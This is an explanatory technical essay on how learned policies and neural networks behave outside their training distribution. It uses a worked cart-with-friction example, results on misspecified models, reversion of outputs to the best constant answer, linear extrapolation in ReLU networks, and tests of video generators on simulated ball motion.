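# How learned policies behave outside their training distribution: fitting new situations to learned structure, or adapting to features that training left out

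## The question and what would answer it

A policy is a function from what a system observes, and may remember, to what it does. In a learned policy, training sets the function's parameters. Examples are a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands and a language model that reads the record of a game and writes the next move. The training distribution is the limited range of situations that the policy encounters in training, together with how often each occurs. An input or environment is out of distribution (OOD) if the training process would never, or almost never, have produced it. Policies used outside the laboratory routinely encounter such cases, because no simulator or dataset contains everything that matters in the world.

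Sometimes a policy just fails in an unfamiliar situation. When its behaviour is more orderly, it may be doing one of two things. It may be treating the new situation as the closest situation it learned to represent, and acting as it would there. Or it may be changing its behaviour to track a feature that training left out. "Projection" and "adaptation" are working labels for these two patterns. Researchers in different fields describe them in other words or leave them unnamed.

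Fitting a new situation to learned structure and adapting to a feature that training left out can look the same in a policy's behavior. A cart with a dragging brake accelerates slowly, and so does a heavily loaded cart. A controller that can represent only loads may therefore do well on the braked cart as long as the difference between a brake and a load has no consequences.

A trained system's learned family is the set of situations it can represent and tell apart. For a robot policy trained in simulation, the family might be all the masses and frictions in the simulator, though a network may fail to learn some distinctions that its designers included. An unmodelled feature is a property of the environment that affects outcomes but was absent or constant in training. A policy that works out the value of a familiar quantity, such as estimating a load from the first second of movement, is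 doing estimation within the family. Engineers often call this adaptation too, which is reasonable, but it needs nothing from outside the family. It is also what people most often mistake for adaptation in the narrower sense, which means adjusting to an unmodelled feature.

### What can be new about a situation

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines "new" fairly exactly. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding good outcomes, usually describes an environment by its possible states, the available actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. The survey adds a context, a seed or list of parameters that picks one environment out of a collection and stays fixed throughout an episode. Training uses one set of contexts and testing uses another. *CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues,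 2021) presents a benchmark built on the same idea. Its contexts consist, where possible, of physical properties such as gravity, friction or the mass of an object, which the policy may or may not be able to observe.

A test context can differ from training by combining familiar values in a new way. For example, a controller might be trained on light carts on rough floors and heavy carts on smooth floors, then tested with a heavy cart on a rough floor. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. A context can also lie beyond the training range, such as a 9 kg cart for a controller trained on carts of up to 5 kg. This is extrapolation, and a test becomes harder as more factors go out of range together.

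The remaining case is a factor that never varied in training. In Kirk and colleagues' geometry, this is also extrapolation, along an axis on which training occupied a single point. It deserves separate treatment because training cannot select for the ability to handle that factor. If masses ranged from 1 to 5 kg, training rewarded the network for responding to mass, and the trend it learned might continue to 9 kg. If friction was always zero, no training episode distinguished a network that could cope with friction from one that could not. Any ability to handle friction would have to come from elsewhere, such as a general tendency to correct errors.

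Most existing generalisation benchmarks don't test how a policy responds to changed dynamics. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state and 29 vary what the policy observes, but 19 vary the dynamics and only one varies the dynamics alone. They explain that rearranging objects or changing their appearance is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Good results on these benchmarks can therefore be weak evidence of how a policy would respond to an unfamiliar force.

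### Where behaviour can change after training

Some deployed policies are fixed mappings from the current observation to an action or a probability distribution over actions. Their weights (the network's learned parameters) don't change after training, and they don't use earlier observations. Such a policy can still work in a new environment if its behaviour happens to be robust. For example, a controller that pushes harder whenever the cart lags will overcome a good deal of friction without estimating it.

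In other systems the weights stay fixed but the input includes a history, so behaviour can change within an episode. The history is held in the memory of a recurrent network, or in the context of a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) as text or sensor readings. The survey by Kirk and colleagues excludes further training on the test environments but explicitly allows a policy with memory to adjust to the environment it is in. Such a system's latent estimate is the set of internal numbers that summarise what kind of environment it is in.

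Finally, the weights can change through further training on data from the new environment. Weight changes alone do not distinguish adaptation from projection. A policy with fixed weights can adapt, at least in principle, by keeping an estimate in memory of a feature that training omitted. Retraining can still be projection if it only refits a model that cannot represent the feature.

Domain randomisation, a common technique in this field, depends on these differences. It means training a policy in a simulator whose physical parameters vary at random within set ranges. A policy without memory has to find one way of acting that is tolerable across all the parameter settings, whereas a policy with memory can estimate which setting it is facing. Kirk and colleagues explain that a wide spread of simulated contexts makes reality more likely to resemble one of them, which is the hope behind training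 robots in simulation for use in the real world. Randomisation turns what would have been extrapolation into interpolation for every factor that the engineers thought to vary. For a factor they didn't think of, they can only hope that variation in other factors will stand in for it.

In-context learning is improvement at a task from examples in the input, with the weights fixed. For example, a model receives a few pairs of numbers, x and y, then a new x, and produces a y that fits the pattern in the pairs. Without the examples, the improvement disappears. The model may be selecting among functions from its training or working out a new one. Researchers can test which it is unusually precisely in small transformers that learn regression tasks from examples.

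### A cart whose controller has no term for friction

A numerical example illustrates the rest of the problem. A controller pushes a cart with a force F and predicts the acceleration a from the model a = F/m. The controller is not given the mass m, so it estimates m from how the cart responds. Its learned family contains one frictionless cart for each mass. The real cart has a mass of 2 kg and a constant friction of 4 N that opposes the motion, so the true rule is a = (F − 4)/2.

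At a push of 10 N the cart accelerates at 3 m/s². The controller computes m = 10/3 = 3.33 kg, which is two thirds too high. It then correctly predicts 3 m/s² for every further push of 10 N, and an observer who saw only these pushes might well report that it had adapted to friction. But at 20 N the controller predicts 6 m/s², and the cart accelerates at 8 m/s².

Suppose the controller now refits its model to both results by least squares, which picks the mass with the smallest total squared error. The best value of 1/m is (10 × 3 + 20 × 8)/(10² + 20²) = 190/500 = 0.38, so m = 2.63 kg. With this mass, the predicted acceleration is 0.8 m/s² too high at 10 N and 0.4 m/s² too low at 20 N. Repeating each push a thousand times would average out any measurement noise but leave those two errors unchanged.

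| Push | True acceleration | Predicted with 3.33 kg | Predicted with 2.63 kg | Predicted with 2 kg, no friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N | 3 | 3 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 20 N | 8 | 6 | 7.6 | 10 |
| 30 N | 13 | 9 | 11.4 | 15 |

The last column shows that, within the frictionless family, the true mass has a much higher mean squared error over the first two pushes than the false mass of 2.63 kg (4 against 0.4). A controller that can represent only mass therefore fits these pushes better with the wrong mass.

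A model with an intercept, a = (F − f)/m, can represent the missing force. The straight line through the two results has slope 0.5 and reaches zero acceleration at 4 N, which gives m = 2 kg and f = 4 N exactly. This perfect fit is not yet evidence for the model, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points. A third push, at 30 N, does provide evidence, because the cart accelerates at 13 m/s², as the model predicts. Adding that third result to the frictionless fit changes the mass estimate from 2.63 to 2.41 kg. The cart's mass should not depend on how hard it is pushed, so this change suggests that the frictionless model is missing something.

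Statisticians know this pattern from a published example with almost the same structure. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) considers a machine that converts effort x into work y. The model is y = βx with a true β of 0.65, but the real machine loses some work to friction and other causes, so its output follows 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). With unlimited data, the estimate of β settles at 0.605 if the efforts lie between 0.1 and 2, at 0.565 if between 0.1 and 4, and at 0.529 if between 2 and 6. More data from the same range makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. With 91 observations from the highest range, the estimate is 0.528 with a standard error of 0.007, about seventeen standard errors below the true value. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), who studied the machine at length, describe such estimates as biased and over-confident.

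An obvious remedy is to add a flexible unknown function to the model to account for whatever the original misses. With enough data, this gives good predictions within the range of the observations, but not far outside it. It also does not recover β, because for any value of β, some version of the added function makes the total match reality. The estimate approached the truth only when O'Hagan also supplied knowledge about the shape of the loss, namely that it is zero at zero effort and grows from there. The cart was easy because an intercept has exactly the shape of a constant friction. A system can therefore track the effect of a new feature wherever it has data without learning anything that holds beyond that range, and much of what passes for adaptation may be of this local kind.

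### The closest member of the family

What happened to the mass estimate is an instance of a general result. A statistical model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data. The result says where estimation leads in that case, and it measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution p and a model distribution q,

D(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)] dx.

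The KL divergence of q from p is the average, over data drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probability under p to their probability under q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. For the cart, suppose the pushes are 10 or 20 N at random and the accelerometer adds Gaussian noise of known variance σ². The divergence of a frictionless model from the truth is then its mean squared error, excluding noise, divided by 2σ², so the frictionless model with the smallest KL divergence is the least-squares fit, with a mass of 2.63 kg.

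Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied Bayesian updating, in which a probability distribution over parameter values (the posterior) changes as data come in. He showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a particular set of values. That set can hold more than one point, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles within it. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Even when the model is wrong, its estimates converge to the point that minimizes KL divergence. White credits Berk with mentioning this interpretation of the limit in passing, and credits Huber with independently giving very general conditions for convergence.

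*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017) restates the theorem with its conditions. The observations must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and exactly one parameter value, not on the edge of the permitted range, must minimise the divergence. There are also some technical requirements. For Bayesian inference, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that the posterior concentrates near the closest member of the model if the prior gives enough probability to the area around that member and the model is not too complex.

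Fortunati and colleagues give a small example of the same substitution as in the cart case. Someone estimates the variance of Gaussian data assuming that the mean is zero, when it is actually μ. Minimising the divergence gives an estimate of σ² + μ², where σ² is the true variance. If the true variance is 4 and the true mean is 3, the estimate converges to 13, because the variance is the only parameter that can adjust to account for the missing mean. Not every misspecification causes this kind of error, and Kleijn and van der Vaart note that a regression that wrongly assumes Gaussian errors can still recover the right curve.

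The theorem does not extend to neural networks, even though many of them train on a cross-entropy loss and maximum likelihood, as *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) explains, amounts to minimising an estimate of cross-entropy. The theorem concerns an estimator that keeps receiving data from the new environment and refits each time. A network with fixed weights does not refit, and we would need experiments to find out whether its memory works like an estimator of any kind. The theorem's conditions also fail. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so the minimiser is not unique. Training may stop short of any minimum, and a controller that chooses its own pushes does not collect independent draws.

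A model can be close in KL divergence on the training distribution and still behave badly outside it. *Asymptotic analysis of covariance parameter estimation for Gaussian processes* (2014) makes this point for one class of models, where the divergence covers the distribution only at the observed points, not at new ones. At a force of 10 N, a mass of 3.33 kg has a divergence of exactly zero. The theorem gives reason to expect projection from an ideal learner with a restricted family of models, but it doesn't establish whether a given network has that family or learns in that way.

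### Observations that separate the readings

Success alone does not distinguish a policy that fits new situations to learned structure from one that adapts to features training left out. The cart controller performs flawlessly at 10 N with an incorrect mass, and it would perform just as well with the true mass and friction.

A better test is to change the action or task after a good fit, provided that the two readings predict different results in the new case. After the pushes at 10 N, a single push at 20 N distinguishes a forecast of 6 from a forecast of 8. But a controller that recomputes the mass after every push would change its estimate from 3.33 to 2.5 kg after the first 20 N push, and would then predict the next one perfectly. Its record over a long run at each force would be excellent, and only its first response after each switch would show that it was replacing one false mass with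 another.

Errors that persist as data accumulate are another sign, because noise averages out and the error of a closest fit does not. The pattern of the errors also helps. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a term for what the model lacks when the leftover errors vary smoothly with the quantities the experimenter controls, as the cart's errors do when they pass from too high at 10 N to too low at 20 N. Persistent error by itself could equally come from a network that has the right family and learns badly, so it helps to compare the network's outputs with those of a comparator, a procedure whose behaviour is known. A close match to the frictionless least-squares fit, mistakes included, is much better evidence of projection than a poor score.

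The most direct test is whether behaviour follows the new feature itself. The 2 kg cart with friction and a frictionless 3.33 kg cart move identically under a 10 N push, so no system could distinguish them from a history of 10 N pushes alone, and treating them alike is not an error. If the history instead includes pushes of 10 and 20 N on each cart, the policy should predict that a 30 N push will accelerate the cart with friction at 13 m/s² and the frictionless one at 9 m/s². A policy that gives these answers has responded to something other than mass.

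Looking inside the network is a weaker substitute. A linear probe, a simple model trained to read a property from the network's internal activations, can show that the activations contain information about friction, but not that the policy uses it. The effects of giving a policy such information directly are also uncertain. Benjamins and colleagues found that agents with access to it learned faster and generalised better, but *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites findings that direct access does not always help.

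A policy that passes the two-cart test may still not have gone beyond its learned family, because that family can be larger than its designers' list. If the simulator contained gentle slopes, the policy has already been trained on a constant backward force, which is similar to friction on level ground. Its success would then be estimation within the family, and detecting this would require examining the training environments as well as the behaviour.

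## Networks far from their data: falling back to a constant answer

When a network has fixed weights and no memory, training determines its response to every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

As inputs become less familiar, many such networks respond to them less. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the outputs often approach a single value close to the "optimal constant solution", the answer with the lowest average loss on the training data among all answers that ignore the input. A network that does this with a strange image answers almost as if it had received no image. This is neither adaptation nor projection, in which the network would treat the strange image as a particular familiar one.

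### The best answer without seeing the input

The constant depends on the loss function. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If class k makes up a fraction pₖ of the training labels and the network always outputs the probabilities qₖ, the average loss is

−Σ pₖ ln qₖ = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ + D(p‖q).

Only the KL divergence D depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. The best constant is therefore the class frequencies, which for ten equally common classes means a probability of 0.1 each and an average loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. (This is the closest constant to the training labels, while the projection result in the previous section concerns closeness to data from the new environment.)

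Under squared error, the best constant answer is the mean of the training targets. For a network that estimates age from photographs and was trained on three people aged 20, 30 and 70, that constant is 40. Some regression networks output a standard deviation along with the mean. Their best constant answer includes the standard deviation of all the training targets, so falling back to it should make their predictions less certain.

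In control, the mean of the demonstrated actions can be a bad action that no demonstration contained. If half the demonstrations steer 30 degrees left around an obstacle and half steer 30 degrees right, the constant that minimizes squared error is 0 degrees, which drives straight into the obstacle.

### What the experiments measured

Kang and colleagues used eight datasets. Some classifiers were trained on photographs and tested on sketches and artistic renditions. Others were trained on product pictures of furniture and tested on clip art. Other tests used artificially corrupted images, blurred faces, skin images from patients in countries outside the training data, and Amazon reviews by customers outside it. The image networks were convolutional, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer.

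For each test set, a simple classifier learned to tell test inputs from training inputs. Its average confidence served as an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, from 0.5 for indistinguishable sets to 1 for perfectly separable ones. The distance between the network's outputs and the best constant output was measured by KL divergence for outputs that define a probability distribution and by squared error for the rest. This distance fell as the OOD score rose, fairly consistently across losses, architectures and kinds of shift.

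Shrinking outputs would be a simpler explanation, but would not explain why the regression networks that predicted their own spread gave larger spreads as the shift grew. Shrinking could explain the behavior of classifiers trained on balanced datasets, because scores near zero give every class nearly the same probability, which is also the best constant answer for such a dataset.

The OOD score only reflects how easily a classifier can separate two sets, so even a test set made up of one familiar kind of image would score high. The Amazon result is weaker than the others because Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network misclassified, to strengthen the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the outputs towards the class frequencies.

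Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial images of digits, altered slightly to increase the network's loss, moved the outputs away from the constant. Impulse noise did the same in a network that estimated age from faces, although blurring the same faces had moved its outputs towards the constant. The network predicted higher ages for noisier images, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the network reverted under blur but projected under noise, because it treated noise, which training left out, as a familiar quantity.

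### Why the signal fades

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a bias (a set of learned constants) and applies a simple nonlinear function. In a ReLU network, that function replaces negative numbers with zero. After training, the weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the internal representations of training inputs lie mostly along them. The representation of an unfamiliar input lies partly outside these directions, so the multiplication yields a shorter vector. The loss compounds across layers, so if each of five layers passed on 60% of the usual signal, only 8% would remain. The biases do not shrink with the signal, because they do not depend on the input, so in the last layers they largely determine the output.

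Kang and colleagues checked each step on rotated digits and on noisy pictures from CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In the later layers, representations shrank as the shift grew, and a smaller share of each lay in the directions the weights respond to. When they set a late representation to zero and ran the rest of the network, the output was close to the best constant. They saw the same shrinkage in a larger ImageNet network. In the adversarial and impulse-noise cases, where the outputs moved away from the constant, the representations grew, as the mechanism predicts.

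The reason the biases should add up to the best constant is less clear. Kang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified two-class ReLU network with one final bias, the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training points that the network classifies by the smallest margin. This matches the best constant if those points have roughly the same class mix as the whole training set, but the proof does not guarantee that they do. They also proved that the output becomes small when a representation leaves a very narrow set of directions. The evidence that representations of unfamiliar inputs usually leave this set is experimental.

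### Choosing what the network falls back to

Since the constant depends on the loss, a designer can try to choose a loss whose constant leads to cautious behavior. Kang and colleagues gave an image-recognition system a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option, and the system chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten balanced classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the network's predictions approached these values, the system abstained more often.

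Far from its training data, an ordinary classifier reverts to the class frequencies and still names a class. A reward predictor can abstain instead. On four image datasets, the two systems earned similar rewards on familiar images, and the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images shifted further from the training data. But it would abstain in the same way whatever had changed, so abstaining is not evidence that it had represented the new feature.

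In language models, the fallback comes from a narrower set of examples, the unfamiliar ones in the fine-tuning data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. Among the questions the original model could already handle, the correct letters were spread evenly from A to D. Among those it could not, half the labels were B and half were C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's answers moved towards half B and half C, which is the best blind guess for the unfamiliar training questions but not for the whole training set.

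The researchers then relabelled the unfamiliar questions in a trivia dataset with "I don't know", and the fine-tuned model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. A comparison model was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were not assigned specifically to unfamiliar questions, and its answers did not vary with familiarity. The first model therefore distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar questions, and the labels on unfamiliar training questions determine how it answers unfamiliar test questions.

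### Straight lines away from the data

Earlier work found nearly the opposite behaviour. A ReLU network is built from linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear along any straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that trained networks become linear soon after they leave the range of the training data. Their theorem covers an infinitely wide two-layer network trained on squared error with very small gradient steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the output comes within ε of a constant at a distance of order 1/ε. In experiments with finite networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted to the outputs outside the training range always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

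When a ReLU network learns x² on the interval from −3 to 3, its predictions outside that interval can be far from the best constant answer, which is 3 for evenly spread training points. The slope of x² at the right edge is 6, so a ReLU network that continues this slope predicts 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on x² with several kinds of unit. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, also far from 3. A network of GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU common in transformers, grew roughly linearly on both sides and reached about 1,100 at x = 200, where x² is 40,000.

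Extrapolating in a straight line works if the true function is linear and the training data is varied enough. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolated linear functions well when the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training and varied it in testing, the errors were much larger, even though the function was still linear. An unmodelled feature is likewise an input that never varies in training.

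The function must also have no bends outside the training range. The cart with 4 N of friction accelerates at (F − 4)/2, so a network that learned this line from pushes between 10 and 20 N would predict correctly at 30 N. At 2 N it would predict an acceleration of −1 m/s², although a real cart at rest would stay still. More generally, Rocha and colleagues state that a ReLU network can extrapolate a piecewise linear function if training covers every point where the slope changes.

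### Whether the two results conflict

The same network can give a nearly constant answer on an unfamiliar input and become confident when that input is scaled up. In a two-class ReLU classifier with no biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output score by the same number. Suppose a familiar input gives a score of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98% for one class, and an unfamiliar input of the same size gives 0.05, or 51%. With balanced classes the best constant answer is 50%, so the network has nearly reverted to it. But multiplying the unfamiliar input by 100 raises the score to 5 and the probability to 99.3%.

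Reversion to a constant answer applies to inputs that point in unfamiliar directions, and linear growth to inputs of increasing size. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that this growth makes ReLU classifiers almost always very confident at large distances. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence on real images cannot become arbitrarily high, because pixels have a limited range. The theory of Kang and colleagues also covers only inputs of limited size, so it does not contradict the result of Hein and colleagues.

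Rocha and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in architecture. They expect outputs to diverge in regression networks with few inputs and no normalisation, and to converge to a constant where the inputs are high-dimensional, normalisation limits the activations, or the outputs are probabilities. This seems broadly right, but limiting a network's output does not make it return to the best constant. The output could instead stay at a probability of 99.3% or level off at 20. Normalisation doesn't seem necessary for convergence either, since Kang and colleagues found similar shrinkage in networks without it.

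Layer normalisation rescales the activations in a layer to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded for any input, however distant, and that without one the output of a ReLU network grows without limit for some training sets. The paper also reports an experiment in which small networks were trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. R² on the larger proteins was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without, although all the networks scored between 0.58 and 0.60 on familiar proteins.

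These experiments measured accuracy, not distance from the best constant, so they do not replicate reversion to that constant. They do suggest why reversion appears mainly with high-dimensional inputs. The proof of unlimited growth requires training inputs that point in similar directions, but in many dimensions most pairs of training inputs are nearly perpendicular. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that bounded outputs are not always better, because some trends do continue.

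The kind of sensor a robot uses may therefore matter. A controller that reads a few forces and joint angles is closer to the setting Xu and colleagues studied, and might respond to an unusually large force with an unusually large command. A controller that reads camera images is closer to the setting Kang and colleagues studied, and might respond to a strange scene with an average command. Rocha and colleagues consider the average answer more dangerous in some respects because it looks plausible.

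### Changing the coordinates

If a network's behaviour outside its data depends so much on directions and slopes, describing the input differently should change that behaviour. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained two identical networks on sin x between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. One received x itself and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x), known as Fourier coordinates. Both had an error of 0.3% within the training range. Outside it, the network that received x had an error of 155.9%, while the other's error was still 0.3%. The ratio is about 520, but it is imprecise because the smaller error had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points over three training runs. Always answering zero, the mean of the sine over the training range, gives an error of 100%, so the network that received x did worse than the best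 constant.

Fourier coordinates work because they place every x on a circle. The inputs 1 and 2π + 1 become the same point, so every test input coincides with one from the training range, and extrapolation becomes interpolation. The network also receives the answer directly, because sin x is one of its two inputs. The experiment shows how much the right representation can help, but it doesn't show that a network would find that representation itself.

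The training data gave little reason to prefer Fourier coordinates. A polynomial of degree nine stays within 1.1% of the sine inside the training range and diverges from it rapidly outside. If the polynomial had been the true function, the network with Fourier coordinates would have had an error of 99.8%.

Aguilar and colleagues also proved a limit for noisy data. If two rules differ by at most ε (root mean square) in the training range, and there are n observations with noise of standard deviation σ, no test can guarantee picking the true rule with probability above Φ(√n ε/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 200 observations, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.071, the limit is 84%. The sine experiment had no noise, so this limit does not explain its result.

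Good coordinates were often not enough on their own, as the out-of-range errors in four tasks show.

| Task | Network, raw inputs | Network, suitable coordinates | Linear regression, suitable coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, Fourier coordinates | 155.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| x² from x = 2 to 10, logarithms | 85.1% | 83.3% | 3.2% |
| Rates of a simulated chemical reaction, product terms | 24.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
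| Orbital periods of distant exoplanets, logarithms | 79.0% | 60.9% | 3.8% |

Only the Fourier coordinates bring every test input back into the training range. Logarithms turn x² into a straight line, but the test points still lie beyond the training points, and the network did not extend the line to reach them. Linear regression did extend it, because it can only represent straight lines.

Choosing partly wrong coordinates can be worse than using no special coordinates. In a periodic task with four inputs, Aguilar and colleagues gave Fourier coordinates to only some of the inputs. The error outside the training range was between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 with no special coordinates. In a related test, they set the frequency 10% too low. Compared with the exact frequency, this made the error slightly smaller within the training range (0.004 against 0.008) but about thirty times larger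 outside it.

In these experiments, people supplied most of the missing structure. Xu and colleagues similarly found that graph neural networks, which process nodes and the links between them, could compute shortest paths in larger graphs than they had trained on if the designer built the right nonlinear step, such as taking a minimum, into the architecture or the inputs. Training did not reliably produce this structure, even when the network could represent it. Aguilar and colleagues gave sequence models a task that repeated with a fixed period. Position codes with the exact period reduced the error on later positions to 0.2% or less, but models that had to learn the frequencies did not reliably find them.

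The structure need not be a law of nature. A classifier trained on tissue slides from three hospitals did much better on slides from another hospital after a correction based on the physics of staining. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.754 to 0.984. Simply standardising each image's colour channels gave 0.987. The classifier apparently only had to stop depending on colour differences between hospitals.

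Data from just beyond the training range can help to choose among candidate structures, provided someone has included the right one. The candidates for the sine were Fourier coordinates, two polynomials and raw x. A procedure that scored each candidate on such data chose the Fourier coordinates every time. Cross-validation, which scores each candidate on held-out parts of the training range, chose them in 81.3% of trials.

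Pretraining can also supply structure. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, continued the sine with an error of only 8.9%, without special coordinates or further training. Given values of the polynomial instead, it still forecast something close to a sine, with an error of 99.8% against the polynomial's true continuation. The noiseless values were enough to distinguish the two functions, because SINDy, a method that searches for short formulas, recovered the polynomial exactly from the same range. But SINDy was using polynomial terms, and its error outside the range exceeded 9,999% when it was given the sine.

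## Models that predict motion: video generators and planetary orbits

It is hard to tell which of TimesFM's many training series led it to continue a polynomial as a sine. Such questions are easier to answer for models trained from scratch on simulated motion, because the researchers know the physical law and choose every training example.

A model that only predicts motion does not choose actions, so it is not a policy, but a policy can use its predictions to plan. Researchers in robotics and autonomous driving hope to use video generators this way, as "world models". The plans will be poor if the predictions fail in unfamiliar situations.

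### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simulated moving shapes. (A different Kang team studied reversion to a constant answer.) The generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video remains. The autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores videos, stayed fixed during training, so only the diffusion model had to learn how the shapes move.

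The Box2D simulator produced videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball falling along a parabola. The simulated world was 10 units wide, and each video had 32 frames, 0.1 seconds apart. In the training videos, the balls had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 units and speeds from 1 to 4 units per second. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest. Software then measured the error in the balls' speeds in the generated frames.

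Within the training range, the models were almost perfect. For a ball moving at constant speed, the average error was 0.022 for a model with 22.5 million parameters trained on 30,000 videos, and 0.012 for one with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos. The measuring software alone had an error of 0.010.

Outside the training range, with radii down to 0.3 or up to 2 and speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, the larger model's error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce the error. A model with 89.5 million parameters had an error of 0.433 when trained on 30,000 videos, 0.328 on 300,000 and 0.358 on 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

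The autoencoder did not cause the errors outside the training range, since compressing and restoring a video raised the measured error only from 0.0099 to 0.0105. The models also don't seem to have had trouble detecting the speeds. When Kang and colleagues supplied the starting state of a collision as numbers, the errors outside the training range rose slightly, and when they supplied it as text, the errors rose a lot.

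The researchers left gaps in the training data to see what the models did instead of continuing the motion, which an average error doesn't show. One model was trained only on speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4. Given a ball at an intermediate speed, it tended to speed the ball up or slow it down towards one of the two training ranges. When the gap was narrower, or some intermediate speeds were put back, the model mostly kept the right speed. In collisions, too, a model predicted well inside a gap in its training data but badly beyond the data's outer edge. The project's web page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, adds that this held even when the gap was very large.

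In another experiment, two models were trained on videos of balls moving at 2.5 to 4 units per second. One model's videos showed only balls moving right, while the other's also included mirror images, in which the balls moved left. Both models were tested on slower balls moving right. The model trained without mirror images made the slow balls move too fast. The model trained with them occasionally made a slow ball turn round and move left.

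The model occasionally reversed a slow ball's direction, although the three frames clearly showed which way it was moving and no physical law would make a free ball reverse. A ball moving slowly to the right may be nearly as close to a leftward training video as to a rightward one. Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" generalisation, meaning that the model imitates the closest training example instead of applying a rule, which is a form of projection. Because the reversals were only occasional, they are weaker evidence than the systematic shifts in speed.

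### A slow blue ball

If a model imitates the closest training example, its behaviour depends on what counts as close. Kang and colleagues tested this with objects that combined an attribute from one training group with a different attribute from another.

Suppose that all the red balls in training move at 1 unit per second and all the blue balls at 4. The test ball is blue and moves at 1, so it advances 0.1 units per frame in the three frames that the model receives. There are three simple ways to continue the video:

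| Continuation | Colour | Advance per frame | Distance in the remaining 29 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct motion | Blue | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Imitating the red training balls | Red | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Imitating the blue training balls | Blue | 0.4 | 11.6, which is wider than the simulated world |

The slow blue balls always stayed blue but moved much faster than in the frames given to the model. In a control experiment, all the balls were red, so colour and speed could not conflict, and the model predicted speeds accurately even at the extremes. The conflict with colour therefore caused the change in speed.

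A ball's colour has no effect on how it moves, so the slow red balls were the most relevant examples for predicting the motion of a slow blue one. The model's outputs shifted towards the fast blue balls instead. The model had seen both the colour and the speed in training, but not together. A model that represented colour and speed separately would have had no difficulty, so this one seems to have learned them partly as combinations.

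Kang and colleagues conclude that the models preserve an object's colour first, then its size, then its velocity, then its shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned a blue ball into a blue square immediately after the given frames. In all 1,400 test cases, it changed the object's shape to the one paired with its colour in training. Shape also changed when it conflicted with size or speed. When colour conflicted with size, the size changed in all 202 cases.

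Some steps in this order have better support than others. When size and speed varied continuously, the models usually kept both, with a slight preference for size at extreme values. Conflicts between colour and size also changed size only slightly when the sizes varied continuously. The order was the same with the autoencoder from CogVideo, another video generator.

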